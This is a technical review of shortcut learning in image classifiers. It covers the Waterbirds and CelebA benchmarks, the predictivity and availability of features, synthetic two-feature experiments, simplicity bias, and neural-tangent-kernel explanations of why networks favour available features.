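# Shortcut learning in practical vision models: how predictivity and availability decide which features are used

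## Predictive features, available features and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve its task with a property of the data that its developers did not mean it to use. In a typical example from image classification, researchers cut a gull out of one photograph and paste it onto a picture of a bamboo forest. The correct label is still "waterbird", but a classifier whose training images showed waterbirds mostly in front of water may well output "landbird".

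Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of such pictures, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used the bird outlines supplied with CUB, a collection of bird photographs, to cut each bird out of its original background, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, a library of scene photographs. The water scenes show an ocean or natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds.

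A *feature* is any property of an image that a model can use to predict the label, such as the shape of a bill or the colour of the water. The bird is the *core feature* because it defines the class and so should decide the label. The background is a *non-core feature* because it correlates with the label in the *training data*, the labelled images from which the model learns, but doesn't define the class. An image is *congruent* when the bird and background suggest the same label, and *incongruent* when they suggest different labels, as with the gull in the bamboo.

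Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. Few training images break this pattern, according to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

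Some of the labels in Waterbirds are apparently wrong, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on "Corrected Waterbirds", a version with corrected labels.

### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Developers normally set aside a random sample of their images as *test data*, on which they measure accuracy after training. This can expose a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the same correlations hold in both sets of images. On a Waterbirds test set split off at random, a rule that used only the background would be right 95% of the time. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, since those images are 56 out of 4,795.

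Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by balancing the backgrounds in their test set and scoring the four groups separately. The lowest of the four scores is called the *worst-group accuracy*. Their network, a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) that started from pretrained weights, had an average accuracy of 97.3% when they weighted the groups as in the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. This weakness was not visible in the training results, because the network classified practically all the training images correctly, including the exceptions. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a rule that used only the background.

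In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, distinguishing stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels or position, and testing it on more images of the same sort would not reveal which it used. Geirhos and colleagues then tested it on images in which shape and position were no longer linked. Accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using position.

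Decision rules differ in how widely they generalize. Some fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as X-rays from a new hospital or cows on a beach instead of a pasture. Shifts and shortcuts can occur separately. A model can rely on the background for years without a visible error if the background keeps matching the label, and a model that relies on shape can fail after a shift that blurs the shape. A drop in accuracy on new data is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires varying the suspected feature and checking whether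 the predictions change with it.

### Predictivity and availability

If the predictions do follow the background, one possible reason is that the background was a good guide to the label. To separate that reason from others, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels. For a feature with two values, such as land and water, it is the share of images in which the feature indicates the right label. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. They define a *shortcut feature* as a non-core feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

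A small calculation shows why predictivity alone does not settle the matter. Let the bird point to the right label in 99% of images and the background in 90%. (The bird can be "wrong" if, for instance, somebody mislabelled the photograph.) Let the two err independently, and let the classes be equally common. Of 10,000 images, 8,910 have both features right and 10 have both wrong. The remaining 1,080 are incongruent: in 990 of them only the bird is right, and in 90 only the background. On an incongruent image the odds are therefore

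0.99 × 0.10 : 0.01 × 0.90 = 99 : 9 = 11 : 1

in favour of the bird. A classifier that reads both features correctly should follow the bird every time they disagree. That gives it 99% accuracy, against 90% for following the background.

The odds are at least 10 to 1 even if the errors are not independent, because the bird is wrong in only 1% of images, and the images where only the bird is right always outnumber those where only the background is right by 9% of the total. Unequal class sizes matter more. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds in Waterbirds are waterbirds. With those proportions, the odds still favor the bird in both cases, but they drop to about 3 to 1 for a waterbird on land and rise to about 36 to 1 for a landbird on water.

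So if a network follows the background under these conditions, the cause must be how it learns or what it can read from the pixels. Availability is one possible cause and memorisation is another, and the two may act together. A large network can learn the background rule and then fit the 240 exceptions one by one, after which nothing in the training images pushes it to use the bird. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) list memorisation among the reasons why large models take shortcuts. It would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' network was nearly perfect on the training exceptions but poor on new ones.

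The idea of availability risks being circular. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a model use a feature more than "a purely statistical account would predict". If the only evidence that the background is more available is that models prefer it, then availability cannot explain the preference. Availability can help explain it only when an experimenter can change availability separately and predict what happens. Hermann and colleagues try this with formal measures on synthetic data and by altering the backgrounds of bird photographs. One property they vary is a feature's *pixel footprint*, the share of the image it occupies. Availability also depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons, because it is designed to apply the same small filters all over the image.

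An ideal classifier would also give the background some weight. If leaves hide half the bird, for example, the scene behind it is evidence about the species. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each model with the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which has the lowest possible error given the true probabilities. *Reliance* is the extent to which a model's decisions follow a feature, and *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance on the shortcut feature minus that of the optimal classifier.

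The other standard dataset, CelebA, shows how easily one can misjudge predictivity. It contains 202,599 celebrity photographs, according to *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), labelled with attributes such as hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as the non-core feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The same type of network had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% in its worst group, presumably the blond men. This looks like a gender shortcut as clear as the background shortcut in Waterbirds.

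The group counts complicate that reading. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond and 2% of the men, so knowing the person's gender never makes "blond" the better guess, and the rule "woman, therefore blond; man, therefore not" is right in only 55% of images. Gender can still change the decision when the hair colour is unclear. But only 15% of all the training images show blond hair, and that alone would bias a classifier towards "not blond" in doubtful cases. The 41.1% probably reflects both a shortcut and the scarcity of blond examples, in proportions that can't be determined from that figure alone. Hermann and colleagues use the same faces with a different pairing, "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the non-core one.

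### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders

Animals also learn shortcuts. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to understand human language until investigators found that it was responding to the facial expressions of the people questioning it. Geirhos and colleagues also recount a story, from a personal communication in the early 1990s, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Machine learning researchers had described related problems as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and Geirhos and colleagues grouped them under the name shortcut learning.

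Steinmann and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders, which older terminology blurred together. A *spurious correlation* exists when a non-core feature goes with the label in the training data for a task, though the association need not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so a dataset can be full of spurious correlations without every model trained on it taking a shortcut. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. In nature, a bird's anatomy and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so they confound habitat and label. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. They also note that removing confounders would not remove every shortcut, since a model can go wrong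 by predicting a cause from its effect, with no common cause involved.

Steinmann and colleagues also divide spurious correlations by origin. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so the link between duck and water is *world-induced*. If photographers' signatures appear only on the waterbird pictures, the link is *sampling-induced*, because it comes from how someone collected the images. More careful collection could remove the signatures, but a faithful sample of ducks would still show a lot of water. Waterbirds falls between the two. They use it to illustrate a world-induced correlation, but Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% rate at which birds match their backgrounds. A result on Waterbirds shows what a network does at that rate, but it doesn't show how strong the correlation is in photographs collected for other purposes.

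Other papers still use these terms loosely. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey by Wenqian Ye and colleagues, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. They seem to be right, because a model could not exploit a feature that predicted nothing in training. Two papers from 2026 differ in the same way. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* refers to "non-predictive input features" in its definition, while *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* describes "superficial yet predictive cues".

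Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers and found very few that relied on this definition. Researchers objected to correlations because they were irrelevant to the task, failed on unseen data, were socially harmful, or would not have been used by a human. One of these objections can apply without the others, and a correlation that is not causal can still be acceptable. The brightness of moonlit nights predicts the tidal range fairly well although neither causes the other, and a forecaster might find it useful. Steinmann and colleagues make a similar point about the birds. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Anyone with the labels can measure how predictive a feature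 is, but whether it is core depends on what the developers want the model to do.

### Research models and deployed classifiers

One of the most cited shortcuts in medicine comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang recount that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's placement and the share of patients with pneumonia both differed between hospitals, so the token helped to predict the label. The network was a *research model*, meaning that its makers tested it on collected data, and Bell and Wang discuss the harm it could do to patients if a hospital used it. A *deployed classifier* is a model in routine use or authorised for sale. Steinmann and colleagues open with failures "in real-world settings" and illustrate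 them with pneumonia models that depended on hospital identifiers. This way of writing about the subject is common, and it makes the record of failures in deployment look longer than such examples can support.

How much a finding applies to deployed classifiers depends on the method used. With synthetic data, experimenters set predictivity and availability and can compute the optimal classifier, so they can measure how much a model over-relies on a feature. But these experiments cannot show that features in real photographs differ in availability to a similar degree. Mathematical theory can explain why models prefer more available features, at least in networks simple enough to analyse. In controlled experiments on photographs, predictivity is known and the pixels are mostly real, but experimenters have to infer availability or change it by editing the image, and an edit such as enlarging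 a bird also removes some of the background.

Tests of pretrained models, by contrast, examine models that people build on, and an incongruent image shows directly which feature decides the output. But the predictivity of that feature in the original training data is often unknown. Without it, we can't tell whether a preference for texture or background is excessive or about what the data warranted.

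Reports on deployed classifiers are the only direct evidence of failures in use, but they are usually poor evidence about causes, because accuracy can fall at a new site for many reasons besides a shortcut. Interventions help identify causes. If someone masks the background when training a bird classifier and its decisions then follow the bird, the classifier previously relied on the background. Steinmann and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change the dataset, the model or the procedure used at prediction time, and note that many of them require someone to have already found the shortcut.

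## Experiments on synthetic data with two features

Hermann and colleagues generated synthetic data so that they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Each example starts with a label, −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. A fixed procedure turns the hidden numbers into a list of 100 numbers, and the network receives only that list as input.

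### How the generator works

Each hidden number comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is therefore the best guess at the label from that feature alone, and the feature's predictivity ρ is the share of examples in which the sign is right. To obtain a chosen predictivity, the researchers set

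μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which describes areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, because a bell curve centred there has 10% of its area below zero. A predictivity of 0.85 requires about 1.04. Within each class the two numbers also have a correlation of 0.6, so their errors often coincide.

The generator then multiplies each hidden number by a random direction w (a list of 100 numbers with a total length of 1) and by an *amplification* α, and adds the results:

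x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut feature varies over a range 64 times as wide in the input. Amplification can represent a feature that is intense or repeats in many places. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, since anyone who knew the directions could divide by α and recover the hidden numbers.

The other way to alter availability is *nesting*, in which the generator passes the embedded feature through η random layers with an S-shaped function (tanh). A model has to undo more layers to recover a feature with a higher η. The researchers set both amplification and nesting before training, so this measure of availability isn't circular.

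### Reliance and shortcut bias

After training, Hermann and colleagues test each network on 900 *probes*, a grid of 30 values of z_s by 30 values of z_c, each running from −3μ to +3μ. Half of the probes are incongruent. The score is

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of probes and ŷ_i is the network's decision on probe i, equal to 0 or 1. The first sum measures how closely the decisions follow the shortcut feature, and the second does the same for the core feature. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Subtracting the optimal classifier's score gives the shortcut bias.

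For two Gaussian classes of this form, the best possible boundary between the classes is a straight line. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method, finds that line. When the core predictivity is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.6, the formulas give the following values for the optimal classifier.

| Shortcut predictivity | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight | Optimal reliance | Optimal accuracy |
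|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | −0.67 | 90.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.94 | 90.1% |

These values show why a reliance of 0 is the wrong benchmark. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, a network that relied equally on both features would have a reliance of 0 but a shortcut bias of 0.67, because the best classifier relies heavily on the core feature and gains less than one percentage point from the shortcut. Below a predictivity of about 0.78, the optimal weight on the shortcut is even negative, since the shortcut is then mainly useful for correcting errors in the core feature.

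Amplifying a feature also doesn't change LDA's decisions, because LDA shrinks the weight on that feature to match. Any rise in shortcut bias with amplification must therefore come from the network.

### Availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues kept the core predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification. They trained each network on 3,200 examples. The standard network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a depth of 8 and a width of 128, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It used ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The researchers averaged each result over 10 runs.

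When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, so availability can override predictivity. The pattern also held at correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

One trained network has a reported shortcut bias of 0.53, but the reliance this implies depends on the features' predictivities. If the features are equally predictive, the network's reliance is also 0.53, which clearly favours the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the reliance is about −0.14, so the network leans slightly towards the core feature, though far less than it should.

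The network's depth and activation function also affected the bias. With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. When the two features were equally predictive and the ratio was 32, networks with a depth of 2 had more bias with ReLU or tanh activations than with linear ones. Networks with a single hidden layer stayed close to the optimal classifier if that layer was linear, but not if it used ReLU.

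In the simplest linear model, a training step changes the response to a feature in proportion to α², so when the shortcut's α is 64 times as large, the response to it initially grows about 4,000 times as fast. Linear networks still ended up relatively unbiased, which suggests that this faster initial growth doesn't explain the bias by itself. The same paper derives a difference between linear and ReLU networks from the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how very wide networks learn.

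For the nesting experiment, the researchers gave both features the same amplification, kept the shortcut shallow and passed the core feature through additional nonlinear layers. The networks were biased towards the shallow feature, which shows that a feature can be more available without being larger. The result is based on 3 runs per setting, and the researchers had to fit LDA to the latent values because LDA cannot undo the nonlinear layers.

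### A circle and a square

The image version uses the same hidden numbers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour depended on z_s and a square whose colour depended on z_c, and placed them at random, without overlap, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from random starting weights. Instead of varying α, they changed the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels, or from about 0.8% to 4% of the image.

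When the two features were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's size. The network was biased towards a circle four times the original size even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Even the largest circle left most of the image empty, so a feature doesn't have to fill most of it to have this effect.

A ResNet averages its internal responses over the whole image before its final decision, which suggests a possible mechanism. If the circle and square use the same colour scale, a rule based on average colour would give a circle with four times the square's area four times as much weight. To follow the square, the network must also learn to tell the two shapes apart. Hermann and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they treat the footprint, by analogy, as a form of amplification.

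The idea of varying the footprint comes from *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022), which used ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class was a pair of features that appeared together, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. After training a ResNet-18, Wolff and Wolff combined features from different classes in one image and recorded which class the network predicted.

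The more pixels a feature occupied, the more often the network predicted its class. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. They found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture after controlling for size. At a constant size, the network predicted a feature's class less often if the feature's hue varied between images, if its colour resembled another feature's, or if it was missing from some images of the class.

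Wolff and Wolff sum this up as preference = signal − noise, with pixel count as the signal. The formula has no units or weights, so it can rank features that differ in one respect but can't be used to calculate how many extra pixels would offset a given loss of predictivity. They also warn that enlarging a feature only in the test images can create an apparent preference for it. Hermann and colleagues' experiment is stronger on both points because it sets size against predictivity and uses an optimal classifier for comparison.

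### Easy features and difficult features

Availability also depends on factors other than size. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for a sign of it in untrained networks with random weights. They drew objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and showed them to the networks. They then fitted a *linear decoder*, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal responses. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

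This ranking predicted what happened in training. When colour and shape both indicated the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network than shape. When shape and texture both indicated it perfectly, shape was easier to decode. In some layers, the less decodable feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The decoder therefore measures availability independently of the preference it predicts, though with only three kinds of feature, the ranking could have been right by chance.

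Hermann and Lampinen also compared the effects of difficulty and predictivity using strings of 32 bits instead of images. A linear rule could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits, while extracting the difficult feature from the other 16 required a nonlinear rule. A five-layer MLP relied more on the easy feature even when that feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the difficult one had 0.9. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to make the difficult feature worth learning.

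In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "7-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate across seven bands, needs six. They trained fully connected networks on data with one linear feature that was 95% predictive and many 7-slab features that were each 100% predictive.

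The networks reached only about 94% to 95% accuracy on test data. When Shah and colleagues randomised the linear feature, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. Yet the same networks could learn the slabs, because they reached 100% when the researchers removed the linear feature. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions to the linear rule without learning the features that explained them.

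In Shah and colleagues' best-known test, each picture has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. The researchers trained four convolutional networks, then randomised either the digits or the photographs in the test pictures. The networks could no longer separate the classes when the digits were randomised, but randomising the photographs had no effect.

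The photographs were also useful, since one of the networks (GoogLeNet) reached 95.4% when it had to classify cars and trucks alone. But the digits were perfectly predictive, so a classifier that used only the digits already had the lowest possible error on such data. The joined pictures therefore show how completely a network can ignore a second useful feature, while the slabs provide evidence that it uses a worse feature in place of a better one. The joined pictures are also evidence that pixel footprint does not fully explain availability, since the digit and the photograph have equal space and much of the digit's half is blank.

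Later work has repeated the result. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a ResNet-18 trained on images that join a digit and a photograph matched the digit labels on about 99% of test images. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) presents this kind of image as a failure case for a method that regularizes networks by their complexity. Accuracy was about 48% when the digits were randomized and 99.9% when the photographs were randomized.

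Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), shows that networks do not inevitably neglect the photographs. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a constraint meant to force them to learn further features. Networks from later rounds carried more information about the photographs in their middle layers than earlier ones did. However, on a separate test of generalization to new data, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random starting points.

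### More data and different architectures

Hermann and colleagues used a fixed number of training examples, which leaves open whether more data would reduce the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that it can. They treat learning as compression, in which the data are described by a rule and a list of its exceptions. A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one but leaves fewer exceptions. The length of the rule is fixed, while the list of exceptions grows with the dataset, so with enough data the complex rule gives the shorter total description. The theory predicts that networks will switch from simple shortcuts to complex features as data increase, and Marty and colleagues report that networks made this switch on a partly synthetic benchmark.

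The most extensive comparison of architectures is *Sometimes less is more*, by Paren (2026). It compares MLPs with transformers, which process the input as a sequence and are the basis of most language models. Each feature is a *parity*, meaning whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Changing any one of those bits flips the parity, so a model has to find all the positions. Paren makes a feature less available by lengthening the string, and less predictive by making it wrong in some examples.

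With one feature at a time, the architectures had different weaknesses. Transformers handled low predictivity better but had more trouble with long strings. MLPs often memorised noisy examples but learned longer parities as the training set grew.

With two features, this difference between the architectures mostly disappeared. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and Paren varied the other from 6 to 12 bits and from 0.5 to 1.0. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case. This qualifies Hermann and colleagues' result, since here a large enough training set removed the preference for the easier feature. However, the longest string had only 12 bits, and a harder feature could require far more data.

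MLPs and transformers again behaved differently when Paren added more features. In one test, the data had five easy features with a predictivity of 0.6 and one difficult feature that always predicted the label correctly. With 8,000 examples, both architectures often failed to use the difficult feature when it had 10 or more bits. When Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, which makes memorisation impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often got worse.

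Architecture alone may not explain this. At the same width setting, Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and the two also differed in learning rate and regularization. In the two-feature test, the transformer trained for more steps on larger datasets, while the MLP always trained for 10,000. Paren presents the results as a study of contrasts, not a head-to-head evaluation of the two models, neither of which was an image classifier.

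The preference for available features depends on architecture. The clearest evidence comes from Hermann and colleagues, who varied depth and activation function while holding the data fixed. However, Shah and colleagues tested four convolutional networks that differed considerably in design, and none of them used the photographs.

### From two features to photographs

Hermann and colleagues chose amplification ratios of 32 and 64 for their vectors, but nobody knows what ratio would describe a lake behind a gull in an image. The number of pixels a feature covers is easy to measure, but the joined digits and photographs show that a model can rely on one feature over another even when it covers no more pixels.

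Which features networks prefer also depends on the images. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, while Wolff and Wolff found no strong preference between them at equal sizes. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, often classify by texture instead of shape. An artificial texture in a drawn triangle may be much harder to extract than fur or feathers, so a preference measured on one set of drawings is weak evidence about photographs in general.

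The circle and square are also separate, fully visible and the only useful things in the image. In a picture of a bird, the bill, feet or plumage may be hidden or resemble something in the background. To compute an optimal classifier for such pictures, someone must first decide which features to count and how reliably each indicates the label. The shortcut bias then depends on those choices, whereas in the synthetic data it follows from the generator.

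## Mathematical explanations of the preference for available features

The synthetic experiments show that nonlinear networks over-rely on amplified features, but they don't explain why. Several groups have tried to derive this preference from the equations that govern training. Some start from the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. This function measures how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another.

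### The neural tangent kernel

A network's output f(x) depends on the image x and on a large number of adjustable parameters θ. A training step on an image x′ moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error on x′. This also changes the output on every other image x, by an amount proportional to

K(x, x′) = Σ_j (∂f(x)/∂θ_j) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ_j)

If the outputs on two images depend on the parameters in similar ways, K is large, and what the network learns from one image carries over to the other. K normally changes during training, but in the limit of infinitely wide layers it stays at its initial value, which makes the training equations simple enough to solve.

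In an invented training set of two images with the same background, K is 1 between each image and itself and 0.8 between the two. If the network trains on squared error, the sum of its two errors shrinks at a rate of 1.8 and their difference at a rate of 0.2. The network therefore learns what the two outputs have in common nine times as fast as it learns how they should differ. This helps if the images have the same label, but if one shows a waterbird and the other a landbird, the network has to learn everything at the slow rate.

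A larger training set has as many of these directions as it has images. Each direction is a pattern of outputs across the images, called an *eigenvector*, and its *eigenvalue* λ sets the speed of learning. After training for a time t at a learning rate η, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error in that direction remains. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the error in the fast direction is down to 1% when the error in the slow direction is still at 63%. For a continuous distribution of images p, the patterns become *eigenfunctions*, which give a value to every possible image and satisfy

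λφ(x) = ∫ K(x, z) φ(z) p(z) dz

A network can learn a feature quickly if the feature resembles an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue. But speed alone doesn't explain why a fully trained network still prefers such features, because with enough time it also learns the slower ones.

### Four theorems about two features

Hermann and colleagues applied this method to data from their own generator and to two-layer networks. Each feature has a scale a (the amplification) and a class mean μ, which determines its predictivity. One class is centred on m = (a_s μ_s, a_c μ_c), and the other on −m.

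Their first two theorems describe the eigenfunctions. A linear network has only one with a non-zero eigenvalue, which is a linear function of the input. A ReLU network has two. One is the same linear function, and the other is a curved function that has the same value at x and −x, so it can't separate the classes. Both have the same eigenvalue, so the network learns them equally fast. Any bias in this model must therefore come from the shape of the functions and not from a difference in learning speed.

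To look for a bias, Hermann and colleagues multiply one feature by a factor b and calculate how the predictions change. An alignment score compares the predictions before and after, and equals 1 if they differ only by a positive constant factor. The network's *sensitivity* ζ to a feature is the derivative of this score with respect to that feature's b, evaluated at b = 1. If the first derivatives for the two features are equal in size, the researchers compare the second derivatives, and so on.

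According to Theorem 3, every derivative is zero in a linear network, so neither feature has an advantage. According to Theorem 4, the two sensitivities in a ReLU network are equal up to the eighth derivative, and at the ninth they differ by

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670 · (a_s a_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ · (a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²) / ‖m‖¹⁸

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and class mean.

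This rule gives the amount of extra availability that makes up for lower predictivity, which Wolff and Wolff's "signal minus noise" could not provide. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, as in several of the synthetic experiments. The class means are then about 1.04 and 1.28, and their ratio before rounding is 1.24. The rule favours the shortcut if its scale is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. If its scale is between 1 and 1.24 times the core feature's, the rule favours the core feature even though the shortcut is more available. A shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.6 has a class mean of about 0.25, so it would need about five times the core feature's scale to be favoured.

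### Direction without size

The rule gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size. If one of two equally strong features is doubled, the alignment between the old and new predictions is about 0.9999998 under the theorem's definitions. The alignment falls short of 1 by roughly the eighth power of the angle (in radians) through which the class centre turns, divided by 512, so no difference between the features appears before the ninth derivative. It is hard to see how such a small effect could produce the shortcut bias of 0.53 that Hermann and colleagues measured in one of their trained networks.

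The result also depends on how one codes the classes. Hermann and colleagues set the target output to 1 for one class and 0 for the other. To produce these outputs, the network must combine half of each eigenfunction, and the halves add up to 1 at one class centre and cancel at the other. With targets of +1 and −1, the two classes' contributions to the curved eigenfunction cancel, and only the linear one remains. Rescaling a feature then leaves the alignment score unchanged, as in Theorem 3, so the theory no longer predicts the bias even though the new coding adds no information about the images.

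Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes each class has a very small covariance, so its examples lie close to the class centre. Hermann and colleagues derive predictivity from the overlap between the classes, but in this limit the classes don't overlap and both features always predict the class correctly. A "less predictive" feature in the theorem is therefore one whose class centres are closer together. The theorem also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function. They checked both simplifications by fitting models with the actual kernel to 50 training examples, and found the same pattern of preferences. However, the standard deviation in that check was 0.01 and the smallest class mean was 0.1, so all the class means were at least ten standard deviations from the boundary and even the weaker feature was practically never wrong.

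"Unbiased" also has a narrower meaning in Theorem 3 than in the experiments. The linear eigenfunction gives each hidden number z a weight of a²μ, so it strongly favours an amplified feature. The sensitivity is zero only because the network has no second eigenfunction to mix in. The linear networks in the experiments, by contrast, stayed near the optimal classifier because their data were spread out and, with enough training, a linear network approaches the least-squares solution, which, like LDA, cancels the effect of amplification.

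The theorems show a difference between linear and ReLU networks that matches the experiments, but they don't justify Hermann and colleagues' description of shortcut bias as an "inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures".

### Large clusters in linear networks

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) also object to the small-covariance assumption, because real images within a group vary a lot. They analyse linear networks on clustered data. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the congruent images would form the large clusters and the incongruent images the small ones.

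The formulas are simplest when the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles. Let cluster k contain a share π_k of the data, let its centre be at a distance r_k from the origin, and let V be the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k, and the size of its weight in the trained network, are

λ_k = V + π_k r_k²

w_k = π_k r_k / (V + π_k r_k²)

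The network learns the direction of a large cluster faster, since λ_k rises with π_k. It also gives that direction more weight after training. The extra weight depends on the variance. In an invented example, one cluster has 95% of the images, the other has 5%, and both centres are at a distance of 1.

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, large ÷ small | Final weight, large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|
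| 0.001 | 18.6 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 16.0 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.71 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the large one much sooner but the small one almost catches up. When they are more scattered, the difference in speed is smaller but more of the preference remains. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two-layer ReLU networks on four clusters in a plane. Changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary only if the clusters were not too tight.

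The speed result fits the behavior of Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier, which learned the common combinations of bird and background in its first pass through the data and many of the exceptions only later.

This result and the finding that linear networks are unbiased can both hold for the same linear network, because the two groups changed different things. Hermann and colleagues changed a feature's scale, and the least-squares solution cancels that change. Lim and colleagues changed how many images belong to each cluster, which alters the statistics of the task, so the least-squares solution should change too.

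For the same reason, the weight that Lim and colleagues attribute to shortcut features is not necessarily a shortcut bias. Their formula for w_k describes the linear function with the lowest average squared error, so a network that follows it weights common patterns correctly by that standard, even if users would prefer it to perform well on rare ones. Their result is mainly about how common a feature is, whereas availability is meant to capture what remains after accounting for that.

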